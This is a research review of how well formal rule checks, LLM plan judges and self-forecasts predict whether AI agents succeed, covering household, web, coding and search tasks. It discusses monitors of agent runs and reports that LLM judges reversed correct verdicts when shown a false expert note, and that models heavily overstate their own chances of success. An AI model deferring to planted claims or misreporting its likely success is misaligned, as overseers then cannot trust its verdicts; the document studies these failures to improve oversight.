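People did poorly in one study when asked to check formal rules by reading them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people a simple game of capture the flag and a set of rules in temporal logic, and asked whether every plan that followed the rules would win. The participants were right 45% of the time. Guessing would have been right a third of the time, because they chose between "valid" and two kinds of "invalid".

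The participants were better at recognising valid rules than invalid ones, which is the wrong bias for a safety check. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Presenting the rules as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. In a follow-up, also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) reported 65% accuracy and found no significant improvement from active learning, with or without feedback.

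Predicting everything that a set of rules allows is harder than comparing one formula with one sentence, so these results may understate how well reviewers can check translations. Siu and colleagues describe an earlier study, *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which students and researchers who already knew LTL often misunderstood "eventually" and "until" but were better at putting formulas into English than at writing them. It might therefore help if a reviewer put each formula into English without seeing the original rule, then compared that English version with the rule.

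The tap rule shows how easy it is to misread "until". `¬removed U off` requires nothing more once the water has been off for a moment. A plan that turns the water off, turns it back on to fill a bucket, and then takes out the tap satisfies the formula and floods the kitchen. A better version is:

`G((¬removed ∧ X removed) → off)`

G means "always", X means "in the next state", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula requires the water to be off in any state where the old tap is in place but will be out in the next state.

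Test cases can catch this kind of error without anyone having to read the formulas. Someone writes a few plans whose correct verdicts are obvious and runs the checker on them:

| Test plan | Correct verdict | `F off ∧ F removed` | `¬removed U off` | `G((¬removed ∧ X removed) → off)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off, remove, fit | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Remove, off, fit | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
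| Off, on, remove, fit | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |

The flaw in the first formula shows up with the second plan, and the flaw in the second formula with the third plan. A translation that is too weak will accept every good plan, so the most useful tests are bad plans that are almost good. But anyone who forgot that water can come back on would have approved the second formula.

Writing tests and reviewing formulas takes time, so it makes sense to reuse descriptions that have already been checked. A company could have experts check one description of its servers, permissions and safety rules, and have a model translate only the starting state, goal and steps of each new plan. This is close to the Planetarium task, on which the best models now do well. A mistake in the shared description would affect every plan, but people would have more chances to find it and would need to correct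 it only once.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends two checks before rules of this kind are used. The first is to confirm that every relevant requirement in the English policy has at least one formal rule. This can find a missing rule, but it doesn't show that the existing rules are correct. In the second check, a program searches for contradictions, redundant rules and surprising conditions under which the policy allows an action.

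Using a second language model as a critic to compare the translation with the original takes less effort, but the evidence on it is mixed. Rosa and colleagues manually checked 24 of their critic's verdicts and agreed with only 13. The critic had accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. The critic in their main experiments was GPT-4.1-mini, so a stronger model might do better. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) reports a small test on 20 cases in which 96% of the checks that a model accepted held up formally, excluding those the researchers couldn't settle.

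Translation sometimes fails because a rule has two reasonable meanings in English. "Test the update before release" could mean that the update must be tested or that it must pass the test. No checker can determine which one the writer meant. Dantas and colleagues describe translation systems that ask the user when a requirement is ambiguous, which reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.

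## Do scores given to agents' plans predict task success?

Few agents' plans are translated into a formal language, and when a plan is reviewed before work starts, the reviewer is often another language model that gives it a score. In a direct test on household tasks, high-scored plans succeeded barely more often than low-scored ones, so the scores were of little use as forecasts.

### Scoring plans for 134 household tasks

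Oota and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house in which an agent types commands such as "go to countertop 1". A typical task is to clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine. Two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B, attempted the same 134 tasks in five ways:

- **Fixed plan:** the agent writes a complete plan and follows it without changes.
- **Revised plan:** the agent may rewrite the remaining steps after each one.
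- **Sub-goals:** a coordinator splits the task into parts and hands them to workers.
- **Rival plans:** the agent writes up to four plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best finished run.
- **Plan as text:** the agent chooses one action at a time with its plan in the prompt, but nothing makes it follow the plan.

A third model, Gemma-4-26B, scored each initial plan from 0 to 3. Its input contained the goal, the available tools and the plan, but nothing that happened afterwards. Under its rubric, the score depended on whether the plan covered the whole goal, used suitable tools correctly, put clear steps in a sensible order and avoided unnecessary work. A 3 meant a feasible, efficient plan with no important flaws, and a 0 meant a plan that couldn't work or didn't address the goal.

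The table gives the average plan score, the share of tasks that succeeded, and the correlation between the two across tasks in each of two repeats.

| Method | DeepSeek: score | Success | Correlations | Qwen: score | Success | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 2.75 | 55% | −0.031, −0.005 | 2.44 | 56% | 0.045, 0.095 |
| Revised plan | 2.84 | 64% | −0.025, −0.061 | 2.66 | 68% | 0.090, −0.040 |
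| Sub-goals | 2.72 | 85% | −0.060, −0.035 | 2.82 | 74% | 0.140, −0.031 |
| Rival plans | 2.53 | 91% | 0.026, 0.146 | 1.94 | 79% | 0.158, 0.181 |
| Plan as text | 2.84 | 48% | −0.017, −0.029 | 2.76 | 54% | 0.104, −0.045 |

The largest of the 20 correlations is 0.181, the average is 0.03, and 11 are slightly negative. If the scores followed bell curves, the largest would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63 and the average to about 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

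Average scores were no better at predicting which method would work best. DeepSeek's revised plans averaged 2.84 and succeeded 64% of the time, while its rival plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Qwen's rival plans also had the lowest scores and the highest success rate.

That contrast is somewhat unfair, because the rival-plans method tried about three plans per task. But the extra attempts probably don't explain the whole difference, since three attempts and the same kind of judge raised DeepSeek's success rate only from 44% to 53% when it worked without a plan. The other rows don't have this problem. DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 both when it could revise them and when they were only text in its prompt, but it succeeded 64% of the time with the first method and 48% with the second. With sub-goals, its plans scored slightly lower, but it succeeded 85% of the time.

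### Could the test have missed a real relation?

The scores were close to the maximum of 3, which makes any relation to task success harder to detect. If every one of DeepSeek's revised plans received a 2 or a 3, their average of 2.84 means that 84% received a 3 and only about 21 plans received a 2. If all 21 had failed, the correlation would still have been 0.58. The actual correlations were −0.025 and −0.061, so the high scores alone can't explain the lack of a clear relation.

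It may hide a weak relation, though. Qwen's rival plans were furthest from the ceiling and had the two highest correlations in the table. All four correlations for rival plans are positive and average 0.13, while the other 16 average less than 0.01.

The sample is also small, at 134 tasks, so a correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be distinguishable from zero by the usual standard. Only one of the 20 correlations does, which is about what chance alone would produce. A measured correlation of zero could still mean a true one of 0.15. Together, the 20 results make a strong relation unlikely, but they all come from the same tasks, so they aren't 20 independent tests.

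Luck also limits how accurate any forecast can be. Qwen's rival-plans method succeeded on 79.6% of tasks in one attempt and on 89.6% in at least one of two, which implies that about a fifth of the tasks succeeded once and failed once. The correlation between the two attempts was about 0.38. A forecaster who knew only each task's exact chance of success would have achieved a correlation of about 0.62, the square root of that figure. The judge's correlations, 0.158 and 0.181, were well below this.

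A stronger model might judge plans better, since Gemma-4-26B is a mid-sized open model. But when Huang and colleagues tested the smaller Gemma-4-12B on ACPBench Hard, it could usually find the first impossible step in a formal plan. Those problems stated every relevant fact, whereas an ALFWorld agent plans before it knows where things are.

One of the published plans begins by going to the countertop and taking the mug from it. The house had at least two countertops, and the agent found the mug on the second. If the mug had been in a cupboard, the judge would have had no reason to change the plan's score. Another plan, for moving two pillows to a sofa, starts with "Look around and identify the location of a pillow". The rubric gives little reason to mark this step down because it suits any house, but it leaves the difficult part, finding the pillow, until the plan is carried out. A stronger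 judge would also lack information about where the mug and pillows were.

### Ranking plans for the same task

These correlations compare plans for different tasks, so they could understate how well the judge ranks plans for the same task. If some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible, whether a plan succeeds will depend mostly on the task's difficulty. A judge that ranks each task's plans perfectly, but gives about the same range of scores on every task, could then have a correlation close to zero.

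The averages in the table compare plans for the same 134 tasks, but the executor changed along with the plan. A cleaner experiment would have the same executor run several plans for one task many times each, then compare each plan's success rate with its score. Any improvement from choosing the top-scored plan would also depend on how much the plans differ.

Oota and colleagues tested a related judgement by asking models to read a task and choose which of the first four methods would suit it best. The researchers had run every method on every task, so they could look up whether each choice would have succeeded. They then shuffled the choices among the tasks, which preserved how often a model chose each method but removed any fit between method and task.

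The models' real choices of method did no better than the shuffled ones. Across ten combinations of model and benchmark, the difference ranged from −2.5 to +0.9 percentage points, all within the range expected by chance. Letting the models reason before choosing didn't reliably help. Showing them examples of tasks paired with the method that had worked usually improved results, by up to 16 points, but mostly by changing which methods they favoured overall.

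The models may have had little to detect. DeepSeek solved 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks with at least one of the four methods, and 97.8% at least once in three runs of its best method alone. So when one method succeeded on a task and another failed, the difference may often have been luck, which no one could have predicted from the task description.

### When agents leave their plans

A score for a plan can predict success only to the extent that the plan affects what the agent does. In most cases in the plan-as-text setup, agents kept to the declared structure in about 22% to 45% of runs on household, web and coding tasks. They kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, DeepSeek kept to 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps.

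These figures come from a program that matches planned steps to actions. It allows extra actions between steps but counts a single missing or misplaced step as leaving the plan. People can also disagree about whether an agent left its plan. Two annotators who read 100 ALFWorld runs gave the same label to only 71 of them, and the program's labels matched each annotator's about as well as the annotators' labels matched each other.

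When agents depart from their plans, their success rates can hide a real difference in plan quality. Suppose agents that follow their plans succeed 80% of the time with good plans and 40% with bad ones, while agents that depart from their plans succeed half the time either way. If agents follow 27% of their plans, as DeepSeek did on ALFWorld, they will succeed 58% of the time with good plans and 47% with bad ones, a gap of 11 points instead of 40.

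However, departures from the plan can't fully explain the weak correlations. With the fixed-plan method, the executor had to take the steps in order, and DeepSeek completed 87% of them on average. The correlations for that method were still between −0.031 and 0.095.

A more basic problem is that having a plan often made little difference to success, which limits how well a plan's rating can predict it. Without a written plan, DeepSeek succeeded on 44% of the household tasks and Qwen on 53.5%. Adding a plan as text raised these figures to only 48% and 54%, although the judge gave the plans near-perfect scores. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software issues, adding a plan lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 38.4% to 36.0% and raised Qwen's from 17.9% to 22.3%.

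On those coding tasks, agents could also succeed without finishing their plans. DeepSeek solved about 37% of the issues with the fixed-plan method but completed its whole plan in only 1% of the runs for which Oota and colleagues report completion, so nearly all of its successes must have come from runs that left some steps undone. This is possibly because plans can list extra tests or checks that the fix doesn't need. A judge who deducts marks for leaving out such steps would be right about good engineering practice but would learn little about whether the fix will pass.

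An agent can also follow a sensible plan badly. In one ALFWorld run, the plan was to find a tomato, heat it and throw it away. The agent checked the fridge first, as planned, and then found the tomato on the countertop. Although nothing in the plan suggested it would get stuck, it spent the rest of the published run opening, closing and examining the microwave, and never got to the bin.

### Good plans, poor execution on the web

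*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested how web agents perform when the plan is already good. It used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the GameStop nearest to a given postcode and setting it as the home store. Experts had marked the essential stages of each task. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, turned these stages into plans of about three steps, and the researchers corrected the plans by hand.

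With these plans, GPT-5-nano completed every step on 38.5% of tasks and succeeded on 36.4%. With the same plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. A judge who saw only the plans would have had to make the same forecast for all three agents, even though GPT-5-nano succeeded about twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Most of the problems came from clicking and navigating. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go directly to a web address led to a page that didn't exist. All three models were small, cheap ones from 2025, and current agents are much better at using websites. As execution improves, bad plans may account for more of the remaining failures, which would make plan scores more informative.

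Aghzal and colleagues also measured how closely the agents' own plans resembled the human ones. An agent that got stuck could revise its plan once, using what it had learned from the website. Agents completed more steps and succeeded more often with the revised plans, even though these resembled the human plans less. The share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL.

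Some of this improvement may come from having a second try. But the new plans also contained information that the experts' outlines didn't, such as which pages loaded. A judge that scored plans by their resemblance to an expert's would have given higher scores to the plans that worked less well.

### Agreeing with people about a plan

Many evaluations of plan judges compare the judge with human reviewers, not with task results. The ALFWorld rubric is modelled on one from *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford University and the data company Snowflake. GPA stands for "goal, plan, action". The researchers built separate judges for different parts of an agent's work, including one for plan quality.

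The main test used records of a research agent answering hard questions that required web searches. Human experts marked 281 errors in the 59 test records, 14 of which concerned plan quality. With only general instructions, the plan judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found 33.3% of the 14. Handwritten advice about this agent raised the figure to 52.4%, and a program that rewrites prompts raised it to 76.2%.

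These percentages are averages over three runs. Across those runs, tuning the prompt raised the total number of errors found from 22 to 32 out of 42. Another language model decided whether each criticism matched an error the experts had identified. When people judged the matches instead, they credited the handwritten prompt with finding 10 of the 14 errors, or 71%. Using human judges therefore raised the handwritten prompt's score by nearly as much as tuning the prompt did.

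The judge also appeared to raise many false alarms. With the handwritten prompt, only 10 of the 27 plan-quality errors it reported matched errors that the experts had assigned to that category. Some of the other 17 may have been real, because Jia and colleagues found that the experts' original list was incomplete.

A second round of tuning made the judge more consistent. The researchers ran the judge five times on each record and measured the agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha rose from 0.628 to 0.814. The tuning program favoured prompts whose scores varied less from run to run, which doesn't make the scores more accurate, since a judge can give a plan the same wrong score every time.

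Before this second tuning, the judge's plan scores correlated at 0.67 with a human reviewer's on the test records. That is far higher than any correlation between plan scores and task success in the ALFWorld experiment, though the two results aren't directly comparable because the agents, tasks and judges were different. Agreement with people is poor evidence that plan scores predict success, because a person and a model can both judge a plan clear and complete without knowing facts it depends on, such as the location of a mug the agent needs.

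The judge in this study also had more information than it would have had before execution, because it extracted the plan from a record of the whole run. Its prompt told it to ignore the agent's actions and final answer when assessing the initial plan, but this may not have fully prevented them from influencing its scores. Yan and colleagues found that seeing results changed a model's scores for finished runs. Some of the planning errors the judge caught might have been much harder to notice before the run.

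Even a perfect judge of plans would have missed most of the errors in these runs. Only 5% of the marked errors concerned plan quality, while 46% concerned the handling of tools and 50% faulty logic. (An error could belong to more than one category.) Another 37% concerned the choice of tools, which a plan sometimes specifies. A reader of the plan might therefore have caught well over 5% of the errors, but many arose only during execution.

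### Judges that edit household plans

A judge may still be useful for correcting plans. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), one model criticised sequences of household actions and another rewrote them. The sequences came from TEACh, a collection of tasks recorded in a simulated home. The judge marked missing steps and unnecessary ones, such as picking up a potato when the task was to make coffee.

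People annotated 1,408 of the actions. OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the errors they marked, and 93% of the actions it flagged were real errors. A set of hand-coded rules found only 22% of the errors. When Gemini 2.5 was both judge and planner, repeated criticism and rewriting raised the share of errors found to 89%, and 99% of the flags were correct.

The loop ended when the judge flagged no more problems, or after five rounds. For 96.5% of the plans, it ended within three rounds. This figure doesn't measure how many of the plans would work in the simulated home. The judges had trouble with steps whose purpose became clear only much later, such as picking up an object long before using it. If a judge removes such a step, the loop can end sooner with a worse plan.

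Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, came closer to testing whether advance scores help an agent get things done. In their system, two agents search a simulated house for objects and bring them to one place. Before each action, a model lists assumptions about what the agent can't see, such as "the cupcake is in the living room", and proposes an action for each combination. It then estimates how likely each combination is and how much the action would help if it were true. The score is

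likelihood × gain − λ × cost,

where cost reflects the distance to walk or the length of the message to send, and λ sets how much cost matters. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

With GPT-4o mini, the agents needed an average of 42.8 steps with this scoring and 47.3 without it, or about 10% fewer. The test covered only ten tasks, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. The result also depended heavily on λ, the weight on the cost term. When Seo and colleagues halved λ, the average rose to 58.7 steps, which was worse than without scoring. They attribute this to the agents choosing optimistic but risky actions when the model's estimates of likelihood and gain counted for more.

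These scores apply to the next action, and the agent can rescore its options as soon as it has observed its surroundings. A score for a whole plan has to stay accurate despite anything unexpected that happens later.

### Google's critic for coding plans

Google's coding agent Jules writes a plan before it changes any code, and some plans go ahead without a person's approval. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that a second agent now criticises and refines each auto-approved plan before Jules starts, and that this has reduced task failure rates by 9.5%.

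The three-sentence announcement doesn't give the failure rate before the change, the number of tasks, the definition of a failure or Google's method of comparison. It is also unclear whether 9.5% is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If 30% of tasks failed before, a relative reduction would lower the rate to about 27%, while a drop of 9.5 points would lower it to 20.5%.

A relative reduction of that size would be useful but takes a lot of data to detect. With a baseline failure rate of 30%, a randomised comparison would need about 4,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Google could easily have run a test that large on Jules's users, but the announcement doesn't mention one.

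Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the critic can tell which plans will fail. The critic rewrites plans as well as judging them, and rewriting might improve plans on average even if the critic found fault with good and bad plans equally often. Google could test the critic's judgment separately by having it score each plan without changing it, letting Jules carry out the original, and checking whether the low-scored plans failed more often.

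## Can a model forecast success before work starts?

Even without a plan to score, someone about to hand a bug to a coding agent can ask a model how likely the agent is to succeed. A good forecast could prevent a wasted run. Most tests of such forecasts use programming tasks, because hidden tests can show afterwards whether the work succeeded. So far, models have usually been only a little better than chance at telling likely successes from likely failures, and they have greatly overestimated how often they would succeed.

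### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for forecasts at several points in the same job. They picked 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose fixes change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success, using different information each time:

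- **Before the work:** the task description and the existing code, which it could read and search.
- **During the work:** the record of the coding agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.
- **After the work:** the task and the finished patch, meaning the agent's changes to the code.

No estimator could run code or tests. The estimators saw no plan before the work started, and afterwards they saw a finished patch but no result. A model judging a plan would have somewhat more information than an estimator had before the work, and much less than one had afterwards.

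| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast before | Average forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Every average forecast was at least 34 percentage points too high. Gemini's forecasts were the worst, averaging 99% before the work, which left almost no room to rate one task as harder than another. After the work, it still predicted 77% success but had achieved only 22%. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

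These forecasts scored worse than giving the same probability every time. The best Brier score any model achieved, before or after the work and with any prompt, was 0.26 (lower is better). Always answering "50%" would have scored 0.25, and always answering with each model's base rate would have scored between 0.17 and 0.23.

Asking several models instead of one wouldn't have helped much either. Before work started, all three models made the same prediction (success or failure) on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

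The estimates fell during the work on successful and failed tasks alike, so the decline doesn't show that the models were noticing trouble. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, then rose to 61% when the estimator saw a finished patch. Its estimates fell slightly further on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38). Gemini was a partial exception, because its estimates became better at separating successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

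### Can a finished patch mislead the reviewer?

All three models had a higher AUROC before the work than after it, which is odd because the later estimator could read the patch as well as the task. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer, and that without one the estimator has to think about what makes the task difficult.

One example is a task to add a new dark-mode option from the underlying browser engine to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the work started, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success, with a warning that the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the project the engine is based on, without being able to look it up. The reviewer of the finished patch judged that the logic seemed sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

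The explanation is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. Claude's intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. So the data don't clearly establish that either model did better than guessing at either point, or that either did better before the work than after.

Kaddour and colleagues call the agreement across the three models suggestive, but chance alone would produce it at least a quarter of the time, and more often if the same tasks tend to mislead all three. Confirming a gap as large as Claude's would take roughly 600 to 900 tasks, and one as small as GPT's would take a few thousand.

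Another result fits the explanation less well. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of the two estimates for each task, GPT's AUROC was 0.68, up from 0.62 for the early estimate alone. If seeing the patch only misled the reviewer, adding its estimate shouldn't have helped. This difference could also be noise.

GPT and Gemini also reviewed each other's patches on 25 tasks, as a test of whether models are too generous to their own work. Both preferred GPT's patches. GPT gave its own an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. GPT solved more of the 100 tasks, so its higher scores may reflect better patches rather than favouritism, though both reviewers were still far too optimistic about them.

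Even a reliable advantage for early forecasts would say little about choosing between plans for the same task, because these AUROCs compare different tasks.

### Asking for bugs instead of approval

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a different prompt for reviewing finished patches. They told the model to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating the chance of success, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct.

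On one task, the agent had to make the book catalogue Open Library return an extra identifier with its search results. Its patch, which failed, added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the existing code and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the identifier before returning the results, and put the chance at 25%.

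The bug-hunting prompt also improved calibration overall. The average gap between forecasts and success rates fell from 42 to 30 points for GPT, from 37 to 24 for Claude and from 66 to 53 for Gemini. Each review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

But calibration can improve without the model getting any better at spotting bad patches. Here are four invented tasks, with two ways to correct the same overconfidence:

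| Task | Result | Original estimate | All estimates lowered by 25 points | Only failures lowered, by 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 90% | 65% | 90% |
| B | Failure | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| C | Success | 70% | 45% | 70% |
| D | Failure | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| Average | 50% succeed | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Brier score | | 0.275 | 0.2125 | 0.05 |

Both corrections bring the average forecast down to the true success rate. Lowering every estimate equally leaves the tasks in the same order, so B still ranks above C even though B fails and C succeeds. Lowering only the estimates for the tasks that fail ranks both successful tasks above them.

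For GPT, the bug-hunting prompt had almost exactly the effect shown in the fourth column. It lowered the estimates by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed, and AUROC went from 0.58 to 0.55. The prompt seems to have helped the other two models somewhat in telling passing patches from failing ones. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on patches that passed and 16 on patches that failed, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 and 18 points, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57. With so few tasks, though, the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant for either model.

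If all you want is to lower the estimates, you don't need a second review. You can rescale them using past results. The standard method, Platt scaling, converts an estimate *s* into

1 / (1 + e^−(*a*·*s* + *b*)),

with *a* and *b* chosen so that the converted forecasts fit past successes and failures as well as possible. For GPT, this reduced the average gap from 42 points to 1, compared with 30 for the bug-hunting prompt. The paper doesn't state whether the researchers fitted the curve on separate tasks. If they used the same 100, then 1 point is too flattering.

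Rescaling also can't make a model's estimates better at separating successes from failures. If the estimates barely separate the two, the best-fitting *a* is close to zero, so GPT's rescaled forecasts would mostly have been close to its base rate of 35%.

A judge that flags more runs can look better on another common measure, the share of failures it catches. Mohammadi (2026) showed this in *trajectory-judge* by inserting faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, yet the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with those faults. It can't have detected them, because it saw the same text as for the correct runs, which it flagged about as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the share of correct runs a judge flags from the share of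 their faulty copies it flags.

### Betting on its own success

Kaddour and colleagues kept the estimator separate from the agent doing the work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their own chances of success. They began with 1,140 short Python tasks, and the models would get one attempt at each. They warned the models in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Every model was still overconfident, although most had an AUROC above 0.5. More capable models weren't generally better forecasters, except among Claude models, where the more capable ones seemed to be less overconfident and have a higher AUROC.

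The researchers then tested forecasting with a series of bets. A model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. The researchers chose tasks the model could solve half the time on average, so accepting every offer would earn nothing. After each accepted job, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as its failures accumulated, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half of the jobs. Its AUROC didn't rise, so it was no better at telling which jobs it could do. Its profits rose because it had raised its standard for accepting jobs, which made better use of its existing, modest ability to identify the ones it could do.

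So an overconfident forecaster can still be useful to someone who knows how overconfident it is. In the invented example, someone who accepts every task rated 60% or higher would accept all four. Raising the cutoff to 85% would leave only A, which succeeds. Subtracting 25 points from every estimate and keeping the 60% cutoff would have the same effect.

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether forecasts improve as the work proceeds. Ten models worked on 499 software issues from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after each of up to 70 actions, and again after submitting. Only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUROC at the end than after their first action. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

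All the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve, which at first raised their AUROC. But it also rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, and in the later steps their AUROC fell below its starting value.

Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite with Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimates fell during the work. The two studies used different models and also gave the rater different roles. In one, the agent rated a job it was doing itself, and in the other, a separate agent read the record. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. In both studies, a model's rising or falling confidence partway through a coding task was poor evidence of how the task would end.

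### When early confidence means little

Research agents' confidence predicted success well only at the end of their work in one study. In *Last Step Matters* (August 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues gave five open-weight models 646 difficult questions, most of which required long web searches. The agents stated their confidence with each search or page visit. In runs of at least 11 steps, the average AUROC for confidence was at most 0.60 at the halfway point, still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps, and 0.85 at the end.

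Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to agents changing direction. For one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, then for both together. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. At the next step it opened a page about the correct man, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 85%. A monitor that stopped runs when confidence fell below 60% would have ended this one just before it succeeded.

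Agents often changed direction. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, a program that looks for phrases such as "try a different approach" found at least one change in 87% of runs. An agent's confidence before its last change of direction had almost no relation to the final result, but its confidence afterwards was more informative. For one model, the researchers divided the BrowseComp questions into three levels of difficulty and found the same pattern at each, so it wasn't just a result of agents changing direction more often on hard questions.

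The wording of the confidence question may account for some of the result. The main prompt asked how likely the next step was to find useful information, not whether the agent would eventually succeed. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with two other prompts that did ask about the final answer, but both asked about the chance of success if the agent continued on its current path. An agent can accurately report a low chance of success on that path and still succeed by abandoning it. Similarly, a written plan's score can become irrelevant when an agent departs from the plan.

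Early confidence was more informative on coding tasks. On 89 tasks done by typing commands into a computer, three of the models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. These agents changed direction in only half their runs. Li and colleagues suggest that commands leave lasting changes, which makes it harder to start again from a different idea.

Those final figures are much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for ordinary reviews of finished patches. One likely reason is that Li's agents could run commands and see the output, while Kaddour's reviewers could only read. But this is a guess, because the tasks and models also differed, and most of the agents Barkan and colleagues tested gained little from working on the problem.

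A second model monitoring an agent's work may detect likely failure earlier than the agent's own confidence does. Li and colleagues used GLM-5.1 to check unfinished BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence scored higher, at 0.93 to the monitor's 0.81. But the monitor needs a record of the agent's behaviour, so it can't offer this advantage before work starts.

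### How far does knowing the result move a rating?

All these estimators worked without knowing the result. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, provides a good measure of how much knowing the result changes people's judgments. It includes Baron and Hershey's story about the heart operation. On the same scale as in the original study, people rated the decision to operate 1.66 on average if the patient lived and 0.88 if he died. In a later wave of the survey, the ratings were 1.64 and 1.04. The questionnaire appears to give an 8% risk of death in the version where the patient lives and 2% in the version where he dies. If so, people gave the lower rating to the decision with the better odds.

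Researchers do not seem to have run an equivalent experiment in which a language model rates the same plan with randomly assigned results. The closest evidence on hindsight concerns judgements of legal responsibility. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 replication by Almeida and colleagues in which hindsight affected language models' judgements much more than people's.

A false report of the result can change a model's verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models tools for checking work, such as running code or querying a database, and had them judge finished agent runs. Each model judged a run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then judged the run three more times with a note claiming that an expert had reviewed it and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the initially correct verdicts, depending on the model and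 the type of task.

In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. When a note claimed that the agent had failed, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but gave 0.70 and failed the run. In 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge checked the work, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

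This measures how much a judge trusts a claimed result over its own findings. It isn't quite outcome bias, because the note was false and contradicted evidence the judge had gathered. A judge with only a plan to read has no findings of its own to check such a claim against, so it may be even easier to sway.

Withholding information from a judge can also do harm. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found, in tests on seven benchmarks, that what a judge was shown mattered more than which of three judges was used, although the judges' prices differed at least tenfold. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the constraints on them, the revised answers were worse than the originals. But on *AgentJudgeBench*, a set of 3,808 cases of agents using tools, giving judges the correct answer had mixed effects on their reliability.

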